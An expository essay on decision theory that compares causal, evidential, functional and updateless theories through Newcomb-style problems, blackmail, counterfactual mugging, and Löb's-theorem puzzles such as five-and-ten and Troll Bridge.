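A defender of FDT can even deny that there is a guaranteed payoff to turn down. Suppose a predictor reasons correctly about the agent 95 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so that it is right 97.5 per cent of the time. All sides agree that the agent should ignore a forecast that came from a coin toss, so they disagree only about the case in which the predictor reasoned correctly. In that case, no one who would refuse gets blackmailed. So a CDT agent that holds the demand fixed and compares paying with refusing is comparing a real outcome with an impossible one.

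The reply is that the agent's observations can show which case it is in. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and full, an agent might argue that taking both would show that the predictor had made a mistake, in which case taking both is right. A defender of FDT will say that the agent is treating the predictor's accuracy as something it controls. That objection seems right about how the predictor works in general. But an agent that is certain to refuse blackmail, and gets a demand anyway, has conclusive evidence that this particular forecast was wrong. Under FDT, it must set that evidence aside when it chooses.

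One of Schwarz's readers complained that most of his examples of CDT agents doing better were logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are very reliable but not infallible, so nothing in his examples is impossible. Another reader suggested that the person being blackmailed might be a hypothetical version of the victim, imagined by the blackmailer. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real one. A program has less reason to be sure of that if the blackmailer predicts its behavior by running it.

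### Which computation do the agent and the predictor share?

FDT requires the agent to know which things in the world depend on the output of its calculation. MacAskill objects that there is often no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. A predictor's model might print 0 where the agent prints 1, or round its probabilities differently. It might also leave out all the parts of the agent's code that are irrelevant to the boxes.

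A predictor can leave out details of an agent's reasoning without necessarily breaking the link between its forecast and the agent's choice. It may be unable to predict what the agent would draw on a whiteboard but still find it easy to predict that the agent will one-box, because only a small part of the agent's reasoning settles that question, and only that part has to match. If we think of this shared part as controlling both the choice and the forecast, we are also less tempted to say that the agent controls the past. The agent's present deliberation didn't exist when the predictor made its forecast, but a calculation with the same result did.

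But the smaller the shared part, the more people and machines will share it, and this leads to odd results. Schwarz imagines a man who is certain that having a child would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT, he should have a child. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

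A reader objected that no family could get into this position. If each generation has children only because the previous one reasoned the same way, the first generation had no such reason. Schwarz replied that the match between father and son is only probable, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

The example depends on how similar the two choices were. The son's reason for having a child is his belief that his father followed FDT. If the father had no such belief about his own father, he was solving a different problem, and FDT might well have given him a different answer. FDT's advice to the son then depends on whether the two problems count as the same, and its formula doesn't settle that. Most predicted agents can't ignore this difficulty, though an agent can if someone has copied it exactly and modelled it in exactly its present situation.

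### What does it mean to do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents tend to get more of what they want. They suggest it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter for fear that she would learn the correct theory and do worse.

Schwarz thinks which agent does better depends on what one compares. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent have both received the $1 demand, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. The FDT agent does better only if the comparison also counts how often each receives a demand. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he doesn't accept that this makes their choices rational. He thinks a somewhat better test is which theory gets better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

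Any theory can lose if someone sets out to punish its followers, so Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem and not on how it reaches its decision. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, if someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win, even though the punishment depends only on how the agent acts.

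Schwarz argues that this notion of fairness already favours FDT. A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on the opaque box's contents, which the agent doesn't control. Defenders of EDT will want to count evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. His criticism is sound. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point when they answer the dominance argument by observing that each theory has its own notion of dominance, because each holds different things fixed when it compares acts. A neutral measure of success seems no easier to find than a neutral notion of dominance.

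An engineer who only wants an agent to make money can ignore much of this dispute and count lifetime earnings. But even this engineer has an alternative to FDT. Schwarz suggests giving a CDT agent a vengeful streak, so that it would rather see both sides suffer than give in. In Retro Blackmail, the agent would have to value the satisfaction of refusing at more than $50 million. The engineer would also have to put the vengeful streak in the original code, because a CDT agent without it won't add it after the theft, for the same reason that it turns down any other protection.

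### An agent that hasn't settled on a theory

So far the predictor has known which theory the agent follows. Suppose instead that it can predict what a pure CDT agent and a pure FDT agent would each do, but can't tell which of these an undecided agent will become. It puts the chance of FDT at 60 per cent, so it considers one-boxing more likely than two-boxing and fills the opaque box.

A pure FDT agent one-boxes here, because if FDT recommended two-boxing, the predictor would have expected two-boxing from either kind of agent and left the box empty. But the undecided agent is choosing between theories, and the predictor couldn't foresee that choice. The box is full whichever theory the agent adopts, so the agent leaves with $1,000 more if it becomes a two-boxer.

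So even an agent that accepts FDT's reasoning about forecasts has no reason to turn itself into a pure FDT agent for this predictor. It would do better to become an agent that one-boxes only when the predictor could foresee which decision theory it would choose. Like Son-of-CDT, such an agent would treat some predictors differently because of its own history. People who are still weighing the arguments about Newcomb's problem are in a similar position, because their choice may depend on their temperament or on an argument they heard last week. To forecast that choice, a predictor would have to model much more about them than a decision rule.

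### What to do if someone read the code yesterday

The theories give different advice to an agent that learns it has followed the same theory all along and that an accurate predictor read its code yesterday.

| Theory | In Newcomb's problem | In Retro Blackmail, before the researcher decides | In Retro Blackmail, after she releases the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Keep the code | Pay |
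| EDT | Take one box | Rewrite | Pay |
| FDT | Take one box | No rewrite needed | Refuse |

An EDT agent wants the rewrite because choosing it would be good news about what the researcher expects. It can't simply plan to refuse to pay, since once it sees the virus it will prefer losing $100 million to losing $150 million.

CDT's advice changes if the agent may be the researcher's simulation. Let *c* be the probability that it is, and suppose that the agent cares about the original's money. If it is the simulation, choosing the rewrite stops the virus and saves $100 million for the original. If it is the original, the rewrite costs at most $50 million. A CDT agent should therefore rewrite itself whenever *c* is above one-third.

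FDT's advice changes if the agent has only just adopted FDT. Suppose its programmers replaced CDT with FDT this morning, and the predictor read the CDT code yesterday without foreseeing the change. The forecast then depends on what CDT recommends, not on what the agent now calculates. An FDT agent that knows this will take both boxes, and it will pay the researcher if she has already released her virus.

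## Should the agent follow the policy it would have chosen before observing anything?

Observations can harm an agent that others can predict. An EDT agent would like to be known for refusing blackmail, but once it sees the virus it would rather pay, and a researcher who has its code can foresee this. One remedy, called policy selection, is to choose a policy before taking any observation into account. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. The agent then performs the act its policy gives for what it has seen.

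### Two ways to use an observation

CDT and EDT both update on an observation before they compare acts. Policy selection compares whole policies by the agent's starting beliefs. If *o* is the observation and π is a policy, the two methods are, in EDT's notation:

- Updating first: choose the act *a* that maximises E(U | act = *a*, observation = *o*)
- Policy selection: choose the policy π that maximises E(U | policy = π), then perform π(*o*)

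They usually give the same answer. The expected value of a policy is a sum over everything the agent might observe:

E(U | π) = Σ P(*o* | π) × E(U | *o*, π)

If the choice of policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, and the payoff after observing *o* depends only on π(*o*), the agent can maximise its expected payoff by choosing the best action for each observation separately. This is what it does when it updates on the observation before choosing. A predictor can break the first condition by making an observation less likely because of what the agent would do after it, and the second by rewarding the agent in one situation for what it would have done in another.

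Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent selecting policies can always act as if it had updated, by choosing the policy an updating agent would follow. An updating agent can't always imitate a policy selector. So, judged by its starting beliefs, an agent never does worse by selecting a policy than by updating.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. There are four policies. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they are worth:

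| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents update on what they see before choosing, so they take both boxes either way and win $11,000 on average. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible and take it when the million is missing.

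### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein built Retro Blackmail from a simpler case, Counterfactual Blackmail. It has the same threat and sums, but the agent has no chance to rewrite itself after the researcher gets its code.

Once the virus is out, an agent that updates on that fact pays, because refusing would cost it more. But the researcher releases the virus only if he predicts that the agent will pay, so an agent that compares policies refuses, and the researcher leaves it alone. Soares and Fallenstein describe such an agent as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction.

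A version of CDT that selects policies is enough to solve this case, because the researcher reads the code after the policy is in it. An agent using this version would still pay in Retro Blackmail, where she reads a copy made before the policy was added.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent committed to refusing blackmail never suffers for refusing if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a problem in which the best policy costs the agent money half the time. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game when the predictor says the coin landed tails.

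| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The predictor needn't be perfect. If it forecasts payers and refusers with the same accuracy *R*, a policy of paying raises the chance of the prize on heads by 2*R* − 1. The policy is worth having when (2*R* − 1) × 10,000 is greater than 100, which means *R* is above 0.505.

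*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, where Nesov published the problem, works out when different agents would commit to paying. It treats the prediction as a copy of the agent made at a particular time, and assumes that the agent doesn't suspect it might be the copy.

| When the agent can commit itself | CDT | EDT | Policy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor copies it | Pay | Pay | Pay |
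| After the copying, before it learns how the coin landed | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After it learns that the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A CDT agent changes its mind when its commitment can no longer affect the copy, and an EDT agent changes its mind when it learns that the prize is out of reach. LessWrong calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given an early chance to commit would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make when the time came.

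### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) turned this idea into a theory for programs. Dai imagines an AI that has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI has to choose an output, but it can't do so by running S, because the question is what S ought to be.

Dai's agent considers what would follow if its own program, S, returned a different output for input X. Any program that calls S with that input would receive the new output, as would any program that calls a logically equivalent routine. The agent treats the universe as such a program. It is uncertain which one, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might all run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution over these runs. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

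Counterfactual mugging then looks like this, with the coin's sides arranged as in Nesov's version:

```
world(coin):
  balance = 100
  if coin = tails and S("tails") = "pay":
    balance = balance − 100
  if coin = heads and predict(S, "tails") = "pay":
    balance = balance + 10,000
```

If S("tails") is "pay", the balance ends at $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. If it is "refuse", the balance is $100 either way. The agent pays if it judges that its output and the result of predict are closely enough linked. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it knows which output to choose, but it still includes heads in the calculation.

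Dai shows that an agent that never updates can still behave as if it had learned. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw and is scored on accuracy. Its answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in runs that begin with a red ball. In those runs, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best answer is 4/9, the same answer an updating agent would give.

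In the theory's first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses only an act for the observation it has made, so it can fail to coordinate with the choices it would make after other observations. In an example from LessWrong, the agent sees a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Let *q* be the agent's probability that it would have chosen $20 in the other case. If it treats the two choices as independent, choosing $20 has an expected value of 20*q* dollars and choosing $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) dollars, so it takes $10 whenever *q* is below one-third. Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once and always takes $20.

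Philosophers had been developing similar ideas. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating the choice of global policies in 1994. They also note that UDT resembles Meacham's rule of acting as one would have bound oneself to act. That rule treats observations as UDT does but does not share its account of what depends on a program's output. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys a related debate about whether a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences. Some of the arguments she examines defend sticking to the plan by first showing that the procedure behind it is beneficial.

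UDT removes the usual motive for self-modification. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor that hasn't yet read its code would pay up to $999,000 to become a one-boxer in the transparent problem. It would pay up to $100 million to become a refuser if it were sure to meet the blackmailer, and up to $4,950 to become a payer in Nesov's game. A UDT 1.1 agent would pay nothing for these commitments because it already behaves as if it had made them.

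### Would it leave its successors alone?

That argument covers three cases, and an agent that can edit its code might find a reason to do so in some other case. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for general conditions under which it wouldn't. The paper says that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it. Earlier work considered agents that act only on what they can prove, but Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that reason with probabilities, and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

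One model treats a policy as a table of observations and acts, and a self-modifying act overwrites entries in that table. For each such act, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to solder. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it.

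The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Newcomb's problem satisfies it, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent would take. The assumption fails if someone pays agents for having rewritten themselves. When it holds, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, since a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification has the same expected utility.

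The proof is short because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Demski and colleagues want a result that holds even when the agent can't foresee those choices, so they turn to UDT 1.0, which makes its choices one at a time. They first assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts, considered singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's corresponding act. This gives the conclusion they want, but they object that the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it thinks its decisions are good.

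Their third theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the act for just one other observation, and can't install further self-modifications.
- Rewriting itself to do something is worth the same to the agent as pretending to rewrite itself and then doing it anyway.
- The agent is certain that its other choice will come from UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what that choice will be.
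- It is certain that the act that looks best for the other observation on its own also belongs to the best pair of acts.
- It values leaving the other choice to a calculation of the best pair at least as highly as any pair it can name now.

The second assumption implies that a rewrite is worth no more than the best pair of acts the agent could perform without one. The last three imply that the agent expects to do at least as well as that pair if it leaves its other choice to UDT 1.0. So it has nothing to gain from the rewrite.

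The final assumption on the list is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations, which is hard to construct without contradiction, and the limits on self-modification are severe. The theorems show only that the agent won't strictly prefer to change its code, so it might still make a change to which it is indifferent.

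These results also measure everything by the agent's own starting beliefs, so an agent that meets the conditions has as little reason to rewrite itself when those beliefs are foolish as when they are sensible.

### Paying for a world that isn't actual

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed tails. Nesov stresses that the agent will never receive the $10,000, and adds that the offer is unique and that the coin may be deterministic, in which case heads was never physically possible.

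In the discussion of Nesov's essay, one reader replied that if the coin had landed heads and the agent had missed the prize, it would certainly wish it were the sort that pays. Anyone who wants to be that sort must pay when asked. Another reader answered that this describes a different situation, since the coin has already landed on the losing side. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that most people would agree to pay if such offers were a regular part of life. That is probably true, but regular offers would make paying profitable over time, so we can infer little from this about a single offer.

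As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that may be the predictor's simulation has a more ordinary reason to pay. Even a CDT agent should pay if it cares about the original's money and its probability of being the simulation is above 1/101.

In a symmetric version of the game, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on the other side. Agents that would pay on both sides always leave with $9,900, and those that would refuse on both leave with nothing. An EDT agent could pay here without caring about unreal worlds, because paying on tails is evidence that it would have paid on heads. So although this version may seem to favour paying more directly, it shows the value of recognising links between one's choices, which isn't quite the point in dispute.

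Dai's formulation clarifies the dispute. His agent has preferences about how every program on its list runs, and it keeps those preferences when it learns which one it is in. It makes no mistake about the facts, and it pays because it still gives weight to the run in which the coin lands heads. An agent that cares only about the actual run has no such reason to pay. The argument from commitment shows that this agent would have wanted to change itself before the toss, but not that it is wrong to refuse afterwards.

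### Relying on the starting beliefs

One of Nesov's readers proposed a rival to Nesov's predictor, Omega, called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega, without asking them anything. Let *p* be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

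An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared. A UDT agent can't, because its policy would have mattered if No-mega had come instead. Another reader replied that the agent should still consider Omega much more likely than its exact opposite. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about the agent's starting beliefs. If those beliefs are bad, the agent can't correct the resulting policy while it refuses to let later observations change it.

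How much evidence a UDT agent should set aside depends on what the predictor sets aside. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of the game in which the agent can lose $10 or win $100. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent sees some practice tosses. Suppose there are ten practice tosses, and all of them land on the side that would require the agent to pay. The probability that the real toss will do the same is then 11/12. Paying is worthwhile only if that probability is below 10/11, so the agent should refuse if the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these ten tosses. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, UDT recommends paying however the practice tosses landed.

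Following this policy helps an agent whose starting beliefs are reasonable. A real program's earliest beliefs may not be, because it hasn't had time to work out what follows from what it knows. Demski and colleagues note that under logical induction, a theory of belief for reasoners with limited computing power, these early beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that acts on its later, better beliefs unless it has a good reason not to. It would use those later beliefs when its action in one situation has a negligible effect on how likely other situations are and how well they turn out. They offer conjectures about how to build such an agent, but no proof.

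It also isn't obvious which beliefs count as the starting beliefs. If they already include the fact that the coin landed tails, UDT refuses to pay. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one contributor proposed that a program should return whatever output its creator would have chosen for the input it received, given enough time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every input. This sets the policy when the program is written. It also settles a case that worried the contributor, in which two people design AIs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with their code hidden from each other. If both designers would prefer a program that defects, both programs defect. Another reader called the idea "pass the buck" decision theory, and it does make the program's choices depend on how much its creator knew.

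### Keeping faith with one's past self

Schmied suggests in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that much of the dispute would disappear if people stopped treating ideas like FDT and UDT as theories of rational choice. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can be useful. An agent could therefore make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on it would act much as FDT or UDT recommends, out of something like loyalty to its past self.

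Schmied's hardest example is a variant of a problem by MacAskill. The agent can take the left box, or take the right box and spend hours cleaning. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. The agent sees the bomb. In advance, it would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning, so its commitment requires it to take the left box and die. Schmied thinks people will find this easier to understand as keeping a terrible promise than as making a rational choice.

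In a comment on Schmied's essay, Dai objected to conceding that agents should force their future selves to be irrational. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which an agent can simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with choosing and one with commitment. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in a comment on Schmied's own site. He thinks that which act is rational and which decision algorithm is rational are separate questions, and that Newcomb problems show the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. This distinction describes the disagreement fairly, but a programmer still has to decide which kind of rationality to implement.

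Schmied doesn't think the commitment view works in the end. In the introduction to a later series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he then defends. Another reader pointed out that the view also has a practical limit, because an agent that makes the commitment by its current standards will disregard only what it learns afterwards. Schmied replies that people needn't worry about predictions made from their earlier selves, since nobody has been predicting them that closely. A program can't assume this if someone may have copied its code. If it starts out as a CDT agent, the best commitment by its own standards is to become Son-of-CDT, which still pays the researcher in Retro Blackmail.

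## What goes wrong when a program searches for proofs about its own choice?

An updateless agent compares what would happen if its program returned each of its possible policies. But the program is fixed and returns only one, so the agent needs a way to work out what would have followed from the others. One precise proposal is to have the agent search for mathematical proofs.

### Proof-based UDT

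In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent has the source code of the world, U, and its own source code, A, which U contains. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about what programs return and what PA itself can prove.

```
A():
  for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each policy π:
      if PA proves "A() = π → U() = u":
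        return π
  return the first policy in the list
```

The arrow means "if … then". An ordinary search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, so the agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice rather than write a program anyone could run.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program much like this one:

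```
U():
  if A() = "one-box": opaque = 1,000,000
  else: opaque = 0
  if A() = "one-box": return opaque
  else: return opaque + 1,000
```

U tests A twice, first for the forecast and then for the choice. The agent starts with the best conceivable outcome, $1,001,000. U never pays that, because both tests get the same answer from A, and the agent finds no proof that either act leads to it. It then tries $1,000,000 and one-boxes, because U's code shows directly that one-boxing pays this amount. An agent using the same procedure refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, because PA proves that it loses nothing if it refuses.

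This agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent written in another programming language, a proof that one-boxing pays a million will include a proof that the copy gives the same answer. But the procedure works only if such a proof exists, and it may not exist in a world with randomness, or in one where other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

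The account of the Newcomb run also has a gap. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if PA could prove that A doesn't two-box, it could also prove both "if A two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000" and "if A two-boxes, it gets nothing."

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant use a very easy choice to show how much damage this can do. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

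```
A():
  spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
    "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
  if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
  else: return 10

U():
  return A()
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems that no proof could favour the $5 and that the agent should therefore end up with the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the theory can prove the statement. With □P for "P is provable", and ⊢ for "proves", the theorem says:

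if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P

Löb showed that PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P. This is surprising because □P → P seems to mean only that PA's proofs are reliable, so one might expect PA to prove it for every P.

Now let P be the statement "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. A's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so A returns 5.
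3. U returns whatever A returns, so it returns 5. This makes the first half of P true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is an "if" statement with a false condition, which counts as true.
5. P is therefore true if PA proves it. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of A and U, so PA can go through them too, and PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. This is a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the claim that taking the $10 leads to nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take it. Thinking for longer won't expose a mistake, since P is true. Löb's theorem can also help such agents, since two programs can use it to cooperate.

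In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out that step 2 depends on self-knowledge, because a proof can exist without the agent finding it in time. In his version, the agent looks for the payoff of each act separately, so it must know that it would find "the $10 pays nothing" before any other claim about the $10. Without some asymmetry like this, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

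### Choosing better proofs

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for any proof of what both acts pay, starting with the shortest, and take the act that pays more according to that proof. This agent takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove from U's code that each bill is worth its face value.

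Preferring short proofs isn't always safe, though. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. A non-spurious proof has to include the calculation, but a spurious one can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches it. If the calculation is long enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first. If the calculation instead ended in a payment of nothing, the agent might take the right act because of a spurious proof, so a good result isn't evidence that it reasoned well.

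The essay's main example is an agent that receives proofs from a separate program, Q, and checks them before acting. Act 1 yields 5 and act 2 yields 10. Q searches for a proof that act 1 yields 5 and that doing anything else yields at most 5. If Q finds one, the agent performs act 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The agent can check every line without finding an error, and it still gets only 5. So whoever supplies an agent's proofs may be able to steer it without telling it anything false.

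### Would a little uncertainty help?

An agent's doubts about its hardware gave EDT's formula a value, though not always a sensible one. Demski and Garrabrant say that such doubts often make no difference against spurious proofs. A spurious proof concerns what the code returns, and an agent can be sure of that while doubting whether its machine will run the code correctly. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and otherwise expects $5 whichever bill it takes. If it has the spurious proof that taking the $10 bill yields $0, it values that bill at 0.05 × $5 = $0.25 and the $5 bill at $5.

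Predictors add another difficulty. One of Slepnev's readers suggested giving every agent, including each copy, a small chance of being swapped for one that chooses at random, and then calculating the expected payoff given each act. Suppose this chance is 0.001, applies separately to the agent and to the predictor's copy, and the code they share returns "two-box". If the agent one-boxes, that shows only that the agent was swapped. The chance that the copy one-boxes is still 0.0005, so the agent values one-boxing at $500 and two-boxing at $1,500. If a single random event swapped both, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000. Slepnev replied that the method needs the copies' randomness to be correlated, which he thought unrealistic. That seems right, since a fault in one machine is no reason to expect the same fault in another.

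### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov found a fix that works on all the examples so far, and Slepnev's essay describes it. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

```
A():
  for each act a:
    if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
  for each act a:
    find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
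  return the act with the highest u
```

S is a formal theory such as PA. If the agent can't find a payoff for some act, the procedure gives up. Slepnev calls the extra step "playing chicken with the universe". This step is the same as the contrarian program, except that it responds only to proofs.

Suppose S proved that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. A sound S therefore can't prove that the agent avoids any particular act, which rules out spurious proofs because they depend on such a proof.

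In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from U's code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If S also proved that one-boxing pays $42, S could prove that the agent doesn't one-box, because U can't return two different amounts. But the agent would then one-box, so S would be unsound. So if S is sound, the agent finds only the genuine payoffs and one-boxes.

Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" when a reader objected. Soundness is the stronger requirement, because a theory can be free of contradictions and still prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces a theory that is also consistent.

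Anyone who assumes that S is sound can prove that this agent one-boxes, but the agent can't prove this in S. It uses its complete source code to work out what each act pays, but it chooses well only because it can't also work out which act it will choose. Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He adds that nobody knows whether the agent would delete the extra step if it could rewrite itself.

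### Is there a gentler remedy?

Benson-Tilsen asks what else would work for a simple kind of agent. For each act, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA can prove. It then performs the act with the highest recorded payoff. He makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many acts, and the payoff depends only on which one the agent performs.
- PA can prove the true payoff of each act.
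- The agent has a halting oracle and knows the order in which it tries payoffs.
- PA is sound.

Under these assumptions, the agent records either an act's true payoff or the first payoff it tries for that act. If PA proves any false payoff for an act, it also proves that the agent won't perform the act. PA then proves every claim of the form "if the agent performs this act, it gets *u*", so the agent records the first *u* it tries.

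Benson-Tilsen proves that the first payoffs tried and the true payoffs together settle what the agent does. With two acts, and leaving ties aside, it performs the worse act in just one situation: the first payoff it tries for the better act is lower than the worse act's true payoff and also lower than the first payoff it tries for the worse act. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives:

| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | What the agent takes |
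|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 3 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the second row, the agent makes the right choice but bases it on a spurious proof against taking the $5.

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can guarantee the best result only by having the agent start by giving every act a score at least as high as any payoff the agent could get. This has the same effect as playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent won't perform some act, that act would get the top score, and the agent would perform it or another act with the same score. Proof-based UDT as Soares and Fallenstein define it already has this protection, because it goes through the outcomes from best to worst.

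Benson-Tilsen calls his theorem small evidence that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge. The evidence is small because the theorem compares only different search orders for one simple design. An agent that evaluated its acts in some other way might not have to cripple its self-knowledge.

### The troll under the bridge

Playing chicken causes a problem of its own. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost no one believes that PA is inconsistent, so crossing should yield 10.

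Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose PA proves P and the agent crosses. Its code makes it cross only if it has proved a better payoff for crossing. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an act that the agent performs, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. P is therefore true if PA can prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove P, so the agent does not cross.

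*Troll Bridge* criticizes this agent for being certain that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed. It doesn't criticize the decision to stay, because the agent acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross, though we might expect it to cross when it thinks the risk is small. In this version, the agent plays chicken by performing any act to which it gives probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent still concludes, by a similar argument from Löb's theorem, that crossing would be a disaster. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. An agent that learns by logical induction might cross safely for years, gaining 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof.

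One reader thought the agent was sane to refuse to cross. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove about itself. A convincing reply was that a chess player should judge a move by what it does on the board, even if only a lunatic would play it. To imagine taking an action it will reject, an agent that plays chicken must imagine that its logic has failed, much as the agent in the cosmic-ray case could imagine going right only with damaged circuits. *Troll Bridge* makes a similar comparison with EDT and the smoking case, and suggests that proof-based agents also treat their own actions as evidence.

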